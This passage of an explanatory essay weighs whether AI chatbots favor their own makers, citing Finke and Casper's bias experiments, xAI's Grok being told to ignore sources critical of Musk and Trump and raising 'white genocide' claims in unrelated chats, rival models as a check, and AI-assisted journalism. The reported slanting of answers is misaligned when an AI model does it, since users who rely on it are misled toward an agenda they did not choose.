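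Neither experiment shows that a firm trained its models to protect it. Finke and Casper leave open whether developers intended the bias, caused it by accident or had nothing to do with it. A model could become biased toward its maker through training on documents that the maker wrote for other purposes. In their published rules, OpenAI forbids its models to steer users toward an agenda of their own, and Anthropic tells Claude not to privilege the company's interests when helping users. These rules make a deliberate policy less likely, but together with the experiments they also show that a firm can fail to get the neutrality it asks for.

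The clearest evidence of people inside a firm steering a chatbot comes from xAI. In early 2025 Grok had instructions to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI's head of engineering confirmed the change. That May Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The company blamed employees in both cases. Users noticed quickly because the changes were crude. A slant as slight as the one Finke and Casper measured could go undetected for much longer, but nobody has shown that a leading firm has introduced one on purpose.

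### Rival models and better-equipped reporters

Competition makes a biased chatbot less dangerous. A person who doubts what ChatGPT says about OpenAI can ask Claude or Gemini, whose makers would welcome bad publicity for OpenAI. In the terms of Besley and Prat's model, each rival assistant is one more outlet that a firm would have to silence. The OECD observes that developers have repeatedly contested technological leadership in language models, so one firm's version of events is unlikely to become the only one available.

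But few people will check a second model unless they already suspect the first. Rivals also have no reason to correct one another when they share an interest, such as avoiding liability for harm their models cause. Finke and Casper's experiment could not detect that kind of bias because it compared how models treat their own makers with how they treat other AI companies. If every model favored the whole industry equally, the experiment would find no difference.

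AI can also help reporters investigate powerful organizations. In 2024, *New York Times* reporters used AI to transcribe and search more than 400 hours of leaked recordings of activists who disputed American election results. A small newsroom could now search the volume of court records that took Tarbell years. Reporters investigating an AI firm could run an open-weight model from another developer on their own computers. The firm would have no access to their questions or documents, and bias in its model would not affect their work.

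The same technology makes genuine evidence easier to dismiss. The congressman on the Peruvian tape claimed the money was a personal loan, and hardly anyone believed him. Today he could say AI had generated the tape. Reporters will need to show where a recording came from, which may be difficult without exposing the person who leaked it.

Reporters also need records to search. Tarbell relied on testimony that courts and legislatures had compelled, and the best documents about AI firms have often come from similar sources. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public years of emails among its founders. Being a listed company does not require Anthropic to publish the results of its safety tests on unreleased models.
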